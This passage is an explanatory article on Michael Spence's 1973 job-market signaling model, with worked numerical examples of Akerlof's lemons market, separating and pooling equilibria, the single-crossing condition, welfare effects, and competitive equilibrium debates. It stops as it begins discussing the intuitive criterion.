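# Michael Spence's job-market signaling model and the origins of costly signaling theory

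## The problem of hidden quality: Akerlof, Spence and Stiglitz

Job-market signaling is an economic theory of how people can prove an ability that employers cannot see. Michael Spence, an economist just out of graduate school at Harvard, published it in 1973 with education as his main example. An employer has little idea how productive a new applicant will be, and cannot rely on the applicant's word because a poor worker can make the same claims as a good one. But if a degree costs a capable person less than it costs a less capable one, counting effort and time as well as money, employers can learn something from who gets one. In Spence's basic model, this works even if the schooling does not make anyone better at the job.

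Economists have since applied the idea well beyond hiring. Stanford News (2001) gave the examples of a car dealer who offers a warranty to show that his cars are sound and managers who pay dividends, despite the extra tax, to show that their firm is profitable.

All these cases involve asymmetric information, which means that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other side does not. In *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave some everyday examples. Borrowers know more than lenders about whether they will repay, and people buying insurance know more than the insurer about their own risk of an accident. People already knew that sellers sometimes know more than buyers, but until 1970 economists had no account of how this affects a whole market, including the honest people in it.

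### Akerlof's used cars

George Akerlof's 1970 paper *The Market for "Lemons"* began with the large drop in a car's price once it leaves the showroom. Akerlof attributed the drop to what sellers know and buyers don't, rather than to the pleasure of owning a new car, which was the usual explanation. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is good or a "lemon", American slang for a bad car, but a buyer can't tell. Good used cars and lemons must therefore sell at the same price. If that price equaled the price of a new car, every owner of a lemon would sell it and buy another new car in the hope of getting a good one. So used cars must sell for less than new ones, and the owner of a good used car can't get what it is worth. Owners of good cars therefore tend to keep them, and most of the used cars sold are lemons.

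Akerlof compared this with Gresham's law, the old saying that bad money drives out good, though he thought the comparison incomplete. People who spend bad coins and hoard good ones can presumably tell the two apart, whereas in the car market only the seller can tell a good car from a bad one.

The damage can be greater when there are many grades of quality, as Akerlof showed with a small example. One group owns N cars, whose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at x, measured in money. A second group owns no cars and values each one at 3x/2, half as much again as its owner does. If everyone could see each car's quality, every car would have a price that suited both sides. But buyers know only the average quality of the cars on offer.

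Take a price of 1. Owners sell only the cars that are worth less than 1 to them, so the better half of the stock stays off the market. The cars on offer run in quality from 0 to 1 and average 1/2. A buyer values such a car, on average, at three-halves of 1/2, which is 3/4, and nobody pays 1 for something worth 3/4 to him. Cutting the price to 3/4 does not help. The owners of cars between 3/4 and 1 now withdraw as well, the average quality falls to 3/8, and a car drawn from what remains is worth 9/16 to a buyer. The same thing happens at any price p up to 2:

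- average quality of the cars on offer: p/2
- value of such a car to a buyer: 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4, which is less than p

At any price up to 2, buyers value the cars for sale at a quarter less than the price. Above 2, every car is for sale, but the average quality is only 1, so buyers will pay no more than 3/2. No cars sell at any price, even though somebody else would value each car more than its owner does.

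This is adverse selection, the tendency of a single price for mixed quality to drive out the better goods or people. The name comes from the order in which sellers leave. As Spence explained to Ritholtz (2019), in *Transcript*, sellers at the top of the quality range find the average price too low and leave first. Their exit lowers the average quality, buyers eventually notice, and the price drops, which gives the best remaining sellers the same reason to leave.

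It is tempting to blame all this on uncertainty, but uncertainty alone does no harm in the example. Akerlof worked out what happens if the owners are as ignorant as the buyers. Each side then reckons with a car of average quality 1. That is worth 1 to an owner and 3/2 to a buyer, so any price in between suits both, and all N cars are sold if the buyers have enough income to pay for them. Each car moves to someone who values it half as much again, which on an average car is a gain of half a unit, or N/2 in total. That is the amount that one-sided knowledge destroys. Owners as a group would be better off not knowing what they know, or at least if buyers could be sure that they did not know it. (Akerlof also assumed that nobody minds risk as such, so none of the loss comes from nervous buyers.)

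How far the market collapses depends on the numbers. If buyers valued cars at more than twice what owners did, instead of one and a half times, every car could be sold. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences used a simpler version with two qualities, in which trade shrinks without disappearing. If a lemon is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, and a good car is worth 2 to its owner and 3 to a buyer, buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average of 1.5 and 3, weighted by how common each kind is. That average is at least 2 as long as lemons make up no more than two-thirds of the stock, so the owners of good cars will sell. If the share of lemons is higher, those owners leave the market and only lemons are traded.

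Akerlof showed that a market can vanish, not that it must. Not every early reader understood it that way. In *Writing the "The Market for 'Lemons'"*, Akerlof (2003) recalled that two journals rejected the paper as trivial. A third, the *Journal of Political Economy*, sent him careful reports arguing that the paper was wrong because, if it were right, no goods could be traded, yet people sort eggs by grade and sell them. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* then accepted it.

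### Where else it happens, and what people do about it

Akerlof called the car market a finger exercise, and he applied the same reasoning to insurance. He took the term "adverse selection" from insurance textbooks, whose writers had long known the problem, and used it to explain why Americans over 65 had such trouble buying medical insurance. In his account, charging them more doesn't solve the problem, because as the premium rises, healthier applicants drop out and those still willing to pay are increasingly sure they will need treatment. He cited a 1956 survey of 2,809 families in which hospital coverage fell from 63 percent of people aged 45 to 54 to 31 percent of those over 65. These figures fit his explanation but don't really test it, because most Americans with medical insurance had it through group plans, which Akerlof himself linked to employment, and most people over 65 have stopped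 working.

His credit example is in some ways more telling because it includes someone trying to get around the problem. Large banks in Indian cities lent at 6 to 10 percent, while village moneylenders charged 15, 25 or even 50 percent. Akerlof argued that a middleman could not simply borrow in the city, lend in the village and keep the difference. The moneylender knew his neighbors and the middleman did not, so the middleman would attract the borrowers the moneylender had sense enough to refuse.

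The referee's point about eggs was still fair, since grading is one way people cope with hidden quality, and the paper had a section on such "counteracting institutions". A guarantee shifts the risk of a bad product from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by no longer buying anything that carries it. Akerlof thought that chain restaurants cluster along highways because travelers do not know the local places and settle for a name they recognize, while people who live nearby can usually find somewhere they like better. The section also covers licenses for doctors, lawyers and barbers, as well as school and university diplomas. Akerlof added that "even the Nobel Prize", which he received thirty-one years later, serves to some degree as a certificate.

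### From used cars to job applicants

An employer faces almost the same problem as the car buyer. If he cannot tell good workers from poor ones, he will pay everyone roughly the average. The good workers may then go elsewhere or set up on their own. In the worst case, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted, only the least productive remain, at a low wage.

Akerlof had seen this, and he had thought about education before he thought about cars. In 1964 and 1965, as a graduate student at MIT, he was reading economists who treated the higher pay of educated people as a measure of what schooling adds to productivity. He wondered how much of that extra pay reflected what people had learned, and how much came from the school acting as an "egg-grader" that sorted them by ability. He discussed the idea with a fellow student, Joseph Stiglitz, but put it aside because he could not see how to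 turn it into a paper.

Akerlof's 1970 article includes a passage on minority workers. He argued that an employer who cannot judge individual applicants may refuse to hire from a minority group even without prejudice, because he uses race as a rough statistic for schooling and general ability. Good schools could supply a better statistic by grading their students, but only if employers trust the grades, so bad schools hurt even their talented students. Akerlof treated the certificate as the school's assessment of a student and did not ask why a weaker student would not get the same one. Spence treated it as something people choose to acquire, at a cost that differs from person to person.

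Spence came to the question partly by accident. He told Ritholtz that he was tired of libraries and about to abandon his doctorate when Richard Zeckhauser, one of his advisers, decided that he needed more human company. Zeckhauser had him teach a little and take notes for a faculty seminar at Harvard's new Kennedy School. Its members included Kenneth Arrow, a leading theorist of markets, and Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and deterrence. One visitor, Lester Thurow of MIT, spoke about what he called statistical discrimination, in which employers who can see only which group a person belongs to treat everyone in it as average. This hurts the best members of the group and benefits the worst, as in the lemons problem, but with people instead of cars. Spence also knew the insurance version of the problem, because his first paper, written with Zeckhauser, was about insurance markets and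 adverse selection, as he recalls in *A. Michael Spence*, his autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation.

Arrow and Schelling both advised Spence's thesis, and he thanked them in print for "persistently directing my attention to new and interesting problems". Schelling in particular taught him to ask who knows what, and how they could convince someone else of it. Spence had little else to build on. In a joint interview with the three laureates (Löfgren and Crepin 2001, *A. Michael Spence*), he said that people had sent him to study the engineering theory of signal processing, from which he learned nothing useful except the capacity of a fiber-optic cable. He finished the thesis in 1972, and David Kreps, a Stanford economist, later called it "one of the great milestones of economic theory in the past 50 years".

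*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket. The employer does not know what a new worker can do, and may not find out for some time, since the job takes time to learn and may require training first. He therefore uses his experience of earlier workers to estimate how productive a person with given visible characteristics is likely to be. In the simplest case, he offers a wage equal to that estimate.

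An employer who simply asks applicants about their ability may not get accurate answers. In the abstract of his Nobel lecture, *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2001), Spence observed that signals are not complicated when both parties want to exchange accurate information. In a market with hidden quality, they usually do not both want that. A seller who expects to return to the market still has some reason to be honest, which is how Akerlof's brand names work. But most people look for a job only a few times in their lives, too seldom to build a reputation for describing themselves truthfully. Spence deliberately limited his theory to such markets, where, he wrote, the cost of the signal takes the place of reputation.

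Spence then divided the characteristics an employer can observe in an applicant into signals, which the applicant can change at a cost, and indices, which the applicant cannot change. Education is a signal. His main examples of indices were race and sex, and he also included age, which changes, but not by choice. A criminal record is an index once it exists. Whether a characteristic is a signal or an index also depends on the market. People could buy a house to look creditworthy, but the expense so far exceeds the benefit that nobody does, so Spence concluded that home ownership works as an index for lenders.

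Spence borrowed the terms "signal" and "index" from the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1970 book *The Logic of Images in International Relations*, and said his usage was close enough to Jervis's to justify the borrowing. Their usages seem to differ more than he suggested. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis's signals are cheap indications of what a state intends, while his indices are behavior too costly, or too much a part of the state's character, to fake. In Spence's theory, cost makes a signal believable, so a degree that weak students find too costly to imitate works much like one of Jervis's indices.

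Others suspected before Spence that employers value diplomas for something other than what students learn. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traced informal versions of the idea to sociology, citing Berg's 1970 work, and credited Spence with developing it into a formal theory and working out its implications.

### The 2001 prize

In October 2001 the Academy awarded the Nobel memorial prize in economics to Akerlof, Spence and Stiglitz "for their analyses of markets with asymmetric information". They split the 10 million Swedish kronor equally (about $950,000 in total at the time, according to Scientific American).

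The Academy credited each of them with work on a different part of the problem. Akerlof had described the failure. Spence had shown that the better-informed side can set itself apart by taking a visible and costly step. Stiglitz had asked what the less-informed side can do. His best-known answer, worked out with Michael Rothschild in 1976, concerns insurance. A company that cannot see its customers' risks can offer a choice of policies, including one with a lower premium and a higher deductible (the part of a loss that customers pay themselves). It can then identify the safe customers, because they are the ones who accept the higher deductible. Stiglitz's interest in the subject went back to a visit to Kenya, where the question of how much the country should invest in education led him to ask whether schools create skill or merely certify it.

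Economists now call this screening, although Stiglitz used the word in 1975 for what is now called signaling. In the modern sense, an employer screens by offering several contracts and observing which one each applicant chooses. In Spence's signaling model, applicants choose their schooling before they meet the employer.

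## How education can reveal ability, and why its cost must differ between workers

In Spence's model, an employer starts with a belief about how productive people with each level of education will be, and he pays applicants what he expects them to produce. Applicants see the wage for each level of education and choose the level that leaves them with the most after the cost of the education. Some time after hiring them, the employer learns how productive they are. If educated workers turn out better or worse than he expected, he changes his belief, and the next group of applicants faces different wages.

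Spence drew this as a feedback loop. Employers' beliefs shape the wages they offer, wages influence how much education workers get, and employers revise their beliefs after seeing how the workers they hire perform. The model doesn't require anyone to think about signaling, since workers can go to college simply because graduates earn more.

The wages could keep changing forever, so Spence looked for employer beliefs that would stop the changes. He defined equilibrium as a "self-confirming" belief, one that leads to wages, education choices and hires that give the employer no reason to abandon it. Since each stage of the loop produces the next, he could equally have defined equilibrium by wages that reproduce themselves. He preferred beliefs because the employer stays in the market while applicants pass through it.

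An employer's beliefs have to fit only the evidence he gets. If no applicant ever has a certain level of education, nothing contradicts his beliefs about people at that level.

Game theorists now usually leave out the repeated rounds of hiring and use a definition called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In the version for signaling games that Wolitzky (2024) gives in *Lecture 3*, each applicant makes the best choice given how employers will respond, and employers respond as well as they can given their beliefs. For any level of education that somebody chooses, those beliefs must match the mix of people who choose it. For levels that nobody chooses, the definition allows almost any belief, much as Spence's loop does.

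### Spence's example

Spence used two groups of workers. Group I workers have a productivity of 1 and Group II workers have a productivity of 2, where productivity can mean a worker's value to the employer. An amount y of education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, measured in the same units as wages. Education adds nothing to output, so a Group II worker produces 2 with or without it.

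Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units of education has a productivity of 2, and that anyone with less has a productivity of 1. He therefore pays applicants 2 if they have at least y* and 1 if they don't. An applicant who gets some education but less than y* bears its cost and still earns 1, while education beyond y* adds to the cost without raising the wage above 2. So everyone chooses either none or exactly y*.

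For the employer to be right, Group II must choose y* and Group I must choose nothing. If y* is 1.5, workers are left with the following amounts after paying for their education:

| | No education, wage 1 | Education of 1.5, wage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
| Group II | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Each group does what the employer expected. The same comparison gives the limits on y*:

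- Group I stays out if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* > 1.
- Group II gets the education if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* < 2.

Both inequalities hold when 1 < y* < 2. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different types choose different signals, so the signal reveals the type. The employer finds that everyone with y* produces 2 and everyone without it produces 1. He could easily mistake this for evidence that schooling had doubled his workers' productivity. The share of Group I in the population, q1, appears in neither inequality, so the range of y* doesn't depend on how common good workers are.

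If y* is outside the range, the employer may never settle on a belief. Suppose half the workers belong to each group and y* is only 0.8. Education then costs Group I 0.8 and Group II 0.4, both less than the raise of 1, so everyone acquires it, and the employer pays 2 to workers who produce 1.5 on average. If he judges only by his latest hires, he cuts the wage for educated workers to 1.5. He still offers 1 to uneducated workers, since he has not seen any. The raise is now 0.5, which is enough for Group II but not for Group I. The next educated recruits therefore all produce 2, so the employer restores their wage to 2, and Group I starts acquiring the education again.

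If y* is 2.5, the education would cost even Group II workers 1.25 and raise their wage by only 1, so nobody gets it. The employer then pays every worker 1 and discovers that some workers produce 2.

Spence also worked out the range for other costs. Let each unit of education cost a1 to Group I and a2 to Group II. Group I stays out if 1 > 2 − a1y*, and Group II gets the education if 2 − a2y* > 1. Together these give

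1/a1 < y* < 1/a2.

This range exists only if a1 is greater than a2, and it narrows as the two costs get closer. If Group I's cost per unit of education stayed at 1 and Group II's rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the range would shrink from between 1 and 2 to between 1 and about 1.11.

### What has to differ

Now suppose education costs everyone y. Both groups then make the same choice, because both compare a wage of 1 without education to 2 − y* with it. If y* is below 1, everyone gets the education, and the employer who expected a productivity of 2 gets an average of 2 − q1. If y* is above 1, nobody does. The employer then never tests his belief about educated workers, and his belief that all uneducated workers produce 1 is wrong, because they include Group II. If y* is exactly 1, everyone is indifferent, and education would sort the workers only if the two groups happened to make opposite choices.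 Spence concluded that with equal costs education could never convey useful information in equilibrium.

That conclusion depends on both groups gaining the same amount from the higher wage. As *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024) points out, a signal can also separate people who face the same cost but benefit differently. Suppose employers find out halfway through the job who is unproductive and cut those workers' pay back to 1. An educated Group I worker would then gain only 0.5 from the education, while a Group II worker would still gain 1. A course that cost everyone 0.7 would therefore attract only Group II. In Spence's example the gains are equal, so only a difference in costs can separate the groups.

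A hardship that Group I suffers with or without the education does not help education reveal ability. If education costs y for everyone, but Group I also suffers a hardship of 3, such as poor health, then Group I compares 1 − 3 without the education to 2 − y* − 3 with it. The hardship cancels out, so Group I makes the same choice as before.

Compulsory schooling has the same effect even with Spence's original costs. If the law makes everyone complete 5 units, they cost Group I 5 and Group II only 2.5. Despite this large difference, the employer can't tell the groups apart, because every applicant has the 5 units. To stand out, Group II must complete between 1 and 2 more units, for a total between 6 and 7. The groups must therefore differ in the extra cost of acquiring the signal.

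### The single-crossing condition

Economists call the general form of this requirement the single-crossing condition. It holds when each extra unit of the signal costs a higher type less than a lower type. The name comes from a graph with education on the horizontal axis and the wage on the vertical axis. An indifference curve joins the combinations of education and wage that a worker likes equally well. It slopes upward because a worker needs a higher wage to make up for more education, and it is steeper for workers who find education more costly. If the condition holds, any two curves for different types can cross only once.

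In Spence's example the curves are straight lines, with a slope of 1 for Group I and 1/2 for Group II. Starting from a wage of 1 with no education, Group I's line reaches a wage of 2 at one unit of education, and Group II's reaches it at two units. Between one and two units, the same range as before, a wage of 2 is more than enough to compensate Group II for the education but too little to compensate Group I.

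Let c(y, θ) be the cost of education y to a worker of type θ. The condition is that the marginal cost, ∂c/∂y, falls as θ rises, or ∂²c/∂y∂θ < 0. Spence's costs fit the formula c = y/θ, with θ = 1 for Group I and θ = 2 for Group II. The marginal cost, 1/θ, therefore falls as productivity rises.

Cho and Sobel (1990), in *Strategic Stability and Uniqueness in Signaling Games*, stated the condition in terms of choices. If a lower type is willing to accept a larger signal in return for a better response from the other side, every higher type must strictly prefer to do so. This is especially useful when there are more than two types. Suppose there is also a Group III, with a productivity of 3 and education costs of y/3, and that Group II gets 1 unit of education, the least that Group I will not copy. Group III then needs at least 3 units, because the 2 additional units would cost Group II 1, the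 same as the raise it would get by passing for Group III. Group I does not need a separate check, since its cost per unit is higher and the additional units already bring Group II no net gain.

Spence did not use the name in 1973. He wrote that signaling costs must be "negatively correlated with productive capability". Taken literally, this is looser than the modern condition, because a hardship that Group I suffers regardless of its education would also raise its total costs. But Spence defined signaling costs as the costs of changing a signal, so he evidently meant the extra costs. He also pointed out that a signal may work for some jobs and not others, because its cost can fall with one kind of ability and be unrelated to another.

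James Mirrlees had used a similar condition in a 1971 paper on income tax, which Spence later cited in his Nobel lecture. The paper studied a government that can see what people earn but not how able they are. Mirrlees assumed that earning an extra dollar takes less effort for abler people, just as an extra unit of education costs abler workers less in Spence's model. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences therefore called it the "Mirrlees-Spence condition". Other sources reverse the names. For example, *Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing* (2026) defines the Spence–Mirrlees condition as a cross-derivative that keeps the same sign throughout.

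Signaling can fail even when the condition holds. Spence showed this by supposing that education is available only in amounts of 1 and 3. Three units would cost Group II 1.5, which is more than the raise of 1. One unit would cost Group I exactly as much as the raise, so Group I would be indifferent to getting it. If the smaller amount were 0.9, Group I would want it. The levels that would separate the groups lie between 1 and 2, and no school offers them. Spence concluded that signaling also requires enough available levels within the right range of costs.

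Spence also noted that if the costs of education vary at random, some less productive workers will have low costs and some productive ones will have high costs, so employers can no longer tell everyone apart perfectly. He added that education may raise productivity as well as signal it, but if it raises productivity a great deal relative to its cost, everyone will get a lot of education and it may stop working as a signal.

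### Does a signal have to be expensive?

Education is a credible signal in this model because getting it would cost Group I workers more than they would gain. When y* is 1.5, they would bear a cost of 1.5 for a raise of 1. The theory is often summarized as saying that a signal is credible because it is expensive, but this is misleading, since the 0.75 that education costs Group II workers does not deter Group I. If Group II workers enjoyed studying so much that it cost them nothing on balance (Spence treated enjoyment of education as a reduction in its cost), their education would be just as credible, and they would be 0.75 better off.

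The imitator's possible gain matters as much as the cost. If Group II produced 3 instead of 2, and employers paid educated workers accordingly, Group I workers could get a raise of 2 for education that still cost them 1.5. Both groups would then get the education, so it would no longer separate them.

Making education more expensive for everyone does not help employers either. If both groups' costs double, to 2y and y, the range for y* falls from between 1 and 2 to between 1/2 and 1. Group II can now stand out with half as much education, but the smallest amount that deters Group I still costs Group II workers 1/2.

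Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, proved a more general result for a continuous range of types. They studied what share of the benefit of having one's ability recognized is offset by the cost of the signal. If that cost is the difficulty of the signal multiplied by a factor that depends only on type, making the signal harder for everyone leaves this share unchanged, because people choose smaller signals and bear the same cost.

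Under some further assumptions, signaling uses up a share β/(β + σ) of the benefit, where β is the percentage by which the reward rises when perceived ability rises by 1 percent, and σ is the percentage by which the cost of a given signal falls when actual ability rises by 1 percent. In the usual textbook case both are 1, so signaling uses up half the benefit. If σ were 3 and β were still 1, it would use up only a quarter. A larger cost advantage for able people lowers their cost of standing out, but a harder exam does not.

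Biologists have long argued about the same point. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is a handicap that only a strong male can survive carrying. Many biologists were unconvinced until 1990, when Alan Grafen published a mathematical model and said it vindicated Zahavi. He wrote that if a trait signals quality, "it must be a handicap". But Grafen's model assumes, as Spence's does, that advertising costs a worse male more at the margin. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call the two models virtually identical, although Grafen considered the economists' models "fundamentally different" from his. Penn and Számadó also argue that Grafen's mathematics never supported Zahavi's claim that waste makes signals honest. In their view, the cost of cheating keeps signals honest, and honest animals need not bear any cost. Számadó,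 Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, showed mathematically that the cost to an honest signaler can be zero or even negative. The cost they found irrelevant depends on the animal's quality and not on what it asks for, so it cancels out much like Group I's hardship of 3.

The evidence from animals is mixed. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, note that there is little support for the idea that begging is very costly to young birds. However, *Maynard Smith revisited* cites an experiment with blue jays in which honesty persisted when signals were costly and disappeared when they cost little. That result does not settle the argument, because lowering the cost of a signal usually lowers the cost of faking it. The critics seem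 to be right about the logic, but this does not mean honest signals are usually free. In Spence's example, any level of education costly enough to deter Group I also costs Group II at least 1/2.

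## When signals reveal nothing, who gains, and which outcome to expect

Education reveals every worker's productivity in the separating equilibria described above. Spence's example also has pooling equilibria, stable outcomes where all types choose the same signal, so the signal reveals nothing. In some, nobody gets any education, and in others everybody gets the same positive amount.

For the first kind, suppose the employer still expects a productivity of 2 from anyone with at least y* units of education, but thinks that people with less are an ordinary mix of the two groups. Their average productivity is then q1 × 1 + (1 − q1) × 2, or 2 − q1, and he pays them that. Group II does without education if

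2 − q1 > 2 − y*/2, which means y* > 2q1.

Group I, whose education costs twice as much, then gets no education either. If half the workers belong to Group I, any y* above 1 produces this outcome. Everyone earns 1.5, which matches what workers produce on average. The employer never meets an educated worker, so nothing contradicts his belief that such a worker would produce 2.

When q1 is 0.5, a y* of 1.5 therefore fits two outcomes, each of which confirms the employer's belief about people without education. If he thinks they produce 1, he pays them 1, and Group II gets the education to earn more. If he thinks they produce 1.5 on average, he pays them 1.5, and nobody gets the education.

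In the second kind of pooling equilibrium, the employer believes that anyone with less than y* belongs to Group I, and that people with y* or more are the ordinary mix. He pays 1 to those without the education and 2 − q1 to those with it. Group I gets the education if

2 − q1 − y* > 1, which means y* < 1 − q1.

Group II workers also get the required education, which costs them less than it costs Group I. If Group I makes up half of all workers (q1 = 0.5) and employers require an education level y* of 0.4, everyone earns 1.5. After paying for their education, Group I workers keep 1.1 and Group II workers keep 1.3. They would all keep 1.5 if employers dropped the requirement, but a single worker who ignored it while it was in place would earn only 1.

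This outcome can occur even if education costs every worker the same. If education cost everyone y, the condition would still be y* < 1 − q1. Spence concluded that a job can have a stable entrance requirement that conveys no information and serves no function. Stiglitz and Weiss (1990), in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, gave an extreme example. If firms believe that anyone without exactly eight years of schooling is worth nothing, everyone will get exactly eight years. Stiglitz and Weiss called such beliefs unreasonable, but no worker's behavior would ever disprove them.

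### Who gains from signaling

If education did not exist, every worker would earn the average product, 2 − q1. Separation always makes Group I worse off, because its wage falls to 1. Group II keeps 2 − y*/2 after education costs, so it gains only if y* is less than 2q1. The table shows what workers keep when y* is 1.1.

| | Group I | Group II |
|---|---|---|
| q1 = 0.5, no signaling | 1.5 | 1.5 |
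| q1 = 0.5, separation | 1 | 1.45 |
| q1 = 0.8, no signaling | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| q1 = 0.8, separation | 1 | 1.45 |

When the groups are equal in size, every separating equilibrium leaves everyone worse off than they would be without signaling. Group II workers need more than 1 unit of education, which costs them more than 0.5 and leaves them with less than the 1.5 they would have earned without it. No Group II worker gains by skipping the education alone, because the employer would take that person for a Group I worker and pay 1. Each worker is therefore acting rationally, though Spence noted that workers might profit by forming a coalition to upset the arrangement.

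When Group I makes up 80 percent of the workforce, the average wage is so low that Group II workers are better off paying 0.55 for education to avoid it. With the more general costs a1 and a2, Group II can gain only if q1 is greater than a2/a1. In Spence's example, Group II must therefore be a minority. If education cost Group II only a tenth of what it cost Group I, Group II could gain even if it made up almost 90 percent of the workforce. But Group II can always lose if employers settle on a high enough education requirement, y*.

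A Group II worker gains by spending 0.55 on education to raise a wage from 1 to 2, but workers as a whole lose. With q1 at 0.8, the average wage is 1.2 with or without signaling because education doesn't make anyone more productive. Subtracting the cost of education leaves the average worker with 1.09 when there is signaling. Education also moves income from Group I to Group II. A higher y* raises the cost without improving the sorting.

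One objection is that sorting people is useful in itself because it puts them in the right jobs. Spence called this objection "well founded" in 1973, but his example can't show this benefit because everyone does the same job. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* (Spence 1981) added a second job. Suppose Group I workers produce 1 in the first job, Group II workers produce 2 in the second, and anyone in the wrong job produces 0.2. If the groups are equal in size and the employer can't tell them apart, he does best by putting everyone in the second job, where they produce 1.1 on average. If Group II gets 1 unit of education, the minimum that deters Group I from doing the same, he can place everyone correctly and average output rises to 1.5. The education costs 0.25 per worker, averaged over both groups, which leaves 1.25.

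Signaling can therefore make workers better off as a whole, although Group I workers still lose, since they receive 1 instead of 1.1. But if a misplaced worker produced 0.8 instead of 0.2, average output without sorting would be 1.4, and signaling would make workers poorer as a whole. With these numbers, signaling breaks even when a misplaced worker produces 0.5.

Workers can also signal too little. If each group produced 2 in its own job, placing people correctly would raise output, but Group II workers could not earn a higher wage by identifying themselves, so they would not signal. Spence pointed out that everyone could then benefit if employers paid Group II more than it produced and Group I less.

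He also studied a version in which schooling raises productivity and its cost is only loosely related to ability. Most people still get too much schooling, but some very able people whose schooling is unusually expensive, perhaps because their families are poor, get too little. Employers treat these people like the average person with the same education, so extra schooling raises their pay by less than it would if employers could see their ability.

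### Two standards for identical groups

Because several levels of y* are self-confirming, employers can hold two groups to different standards even if the groups are exactly alike. Spence used men and women as his example. The same share of each sex belongs to Group I, so sex alone does not predict productivity, and education costs a woman as much as a man of the same productivity. But employers can see an applicant's sex and keep separate expectations for men and women. One man's choice of education then affects only what employers expect of other men.

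Each sex therefore has its own y*, which can be anywhere between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, high-productivity men keep 1.45 after education costs and high-productivity women keep 1.05. The employer is not prejudiced, and he correctly predicts the productivity of everyone he hires. He doesn't learn that his standard for women is needlessly high, because every woman he sees with less than 1.9 units of education has none and produces 1.

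The two sexes can also end up in different kinds of equilibrium. Let q1 be 0.5, and suppose that men separate at 1.1 while women pool with no education. All women earn 1.5. Productive men earn 2 but have only 1.45 left after the cost of their education, so productive women are slightly better off. In this model, the women's lack of schooling results from the job market itself and doesn't lower their productivity. An outsider might nonetheless conclude that it does, and look outside the job market for the reason they get so little schooling.

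Spence called the disadvantaged group's position a "lower level equilibrium trap" because it persists for reasons inside the market. He showed that such a trap is possible but offered no evidence that it explains actual differences between men's and women's pay.

### Competition between employers

Spence's model does not determine where y* will settle between 1 and 2, but competition between employers might. If y* is 1.5, Group II workers keep 1.25 after education costs. A second employer could offer a wage of 1.9 to anyone with 1.2 units of education. Group II workers would accept because they would keep 1.3. Group I workers would keep only 0.7, less than the 1 they already have. The second employer would make 0.1 on each worker until another employer asked for still less education.

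This can continue until y* reaches 1, where Group I is indifferent between copying Group II and getting no education. The result is the least-cost separating equilibrium, also called the Riley outcome after John Riley, which uses the smallest signal that low types will not copy. Group I keeps 1 and Group II keeps 1.5.

Competition can upset this outcome too. Rothschild and Stiglitz discovered this in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (1976), which models insurance companies screening customers who differ only in how likely they are to have an accident. Each policy sets a premium and an amount of coverage, and a customer can hold only one policy.

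If everyone buys the same policy and the insurer breaks even, safe customers are subsidizing risky ones. A rival can offer slightly less coverage at a lower premium. Safe customers will switch because they give up little, while risky customers will stay. The original insurer then has only risky customers and loses money, so a pooling equilibrium cannot last.

In the only possible equilibrium, risky customers buy full insurance at a price that reflects their risk, and safe customers buy as much coverage as they can get without the risky ones wanting the same policy. The risky customers gain nothing from the coverage that safe customers give up. If few customers are risky, however, an insurer can profitably offer everyone a single policy that both groups prefer, with more coverage than the safe customers had. The separating equilibrium then fails, and since pooling can't last either, the market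 has no equilibrium.

The same thing happens in Spence's example if employers post their offers first and only 10 percent of workers belong to Group I. Under the Riley outcome, Group I workers keep 1 and Group II workers keep 1.5. A new employer can hire everyone without education at 1.8 and make a profit, since they produce 1.9 on average. Competition would raise that wage to 1.9. But then another employer can offer 1.97 to workers with 0.1 units of education. Group II workers would accept and keep 1.92. Group I workers would keep only 1.87 if they accepted, so they would stay at 1.9 with an employer who now loses money on them.

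Rothschild and Stiglitz admitted that they had no simple explanation for why an equilibrium could fail to exist. Riley (1979), in *Informational Equilibrium*, established that with a continuous range of types there is no Nash equilibrium, meaning that someone could always gain by changing only their own offer.

Economists tried to restore an equilibrium by assuming that firms think ahead. Charles Wilson assumed that a firm making a new offer expects rivals to withdraw any offer that becomes unprofitable. With 10 percent of workers in Group I, this assumption preserves the pooling equilibrium at a wage of 1.9. An employer who offered 1.97 for 0.1 units of education would drive out the old offer, attract the Group I workers as well, and lose money because the combined workforce produces only 1.9 on average.

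Riley assumed instead that rivals react by adding offers. An employer who tries to hire everyone at 1.8 then risks a rival offering 1.95 for 0.2 units of education, which would attract only Group II. This risk deters employers from disrupting the separating outcome. Engers and Fernandez (1987), in *Market Equilibrium with Hidden Knowledge and Self-selection*, generalized Riley's idea and proved that the best separating outcome is the only one that survives.

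Neither assumption is obviously right. Rothschild and Stiglitz called Wilson's "a peculiar halfway house" because under it firms drop old contracts but never add new ones, and they doubted that a firm in a competitive market would consider such consequences at all. They found Spence's looser idea of equilibrium reasonable for education, where long delays make it hard to compete by offering different contracts, but less convincing for insurance and credit. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko (2018) showed in *Characterization, Existence, and Pareto Optimality in Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information* that an equilibrium always exists if insurers and customers can choose what information to disclose.

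### The intuitive criterion

When workers choose their education first, as in Spence's model, the problem is instead that there are many equilibria. Azevedo and Gottlieb (2017) describe his model as suffering from "rampant multiplicity", while Rothschild and Stiglitz's often has no equilibrium. The order of moves matters because workers who have already seen every offer take the best one, but workers who move first have to guess how employers will interpret their education. Fear of a bad interpretation can keep them from choosing a different level of education.

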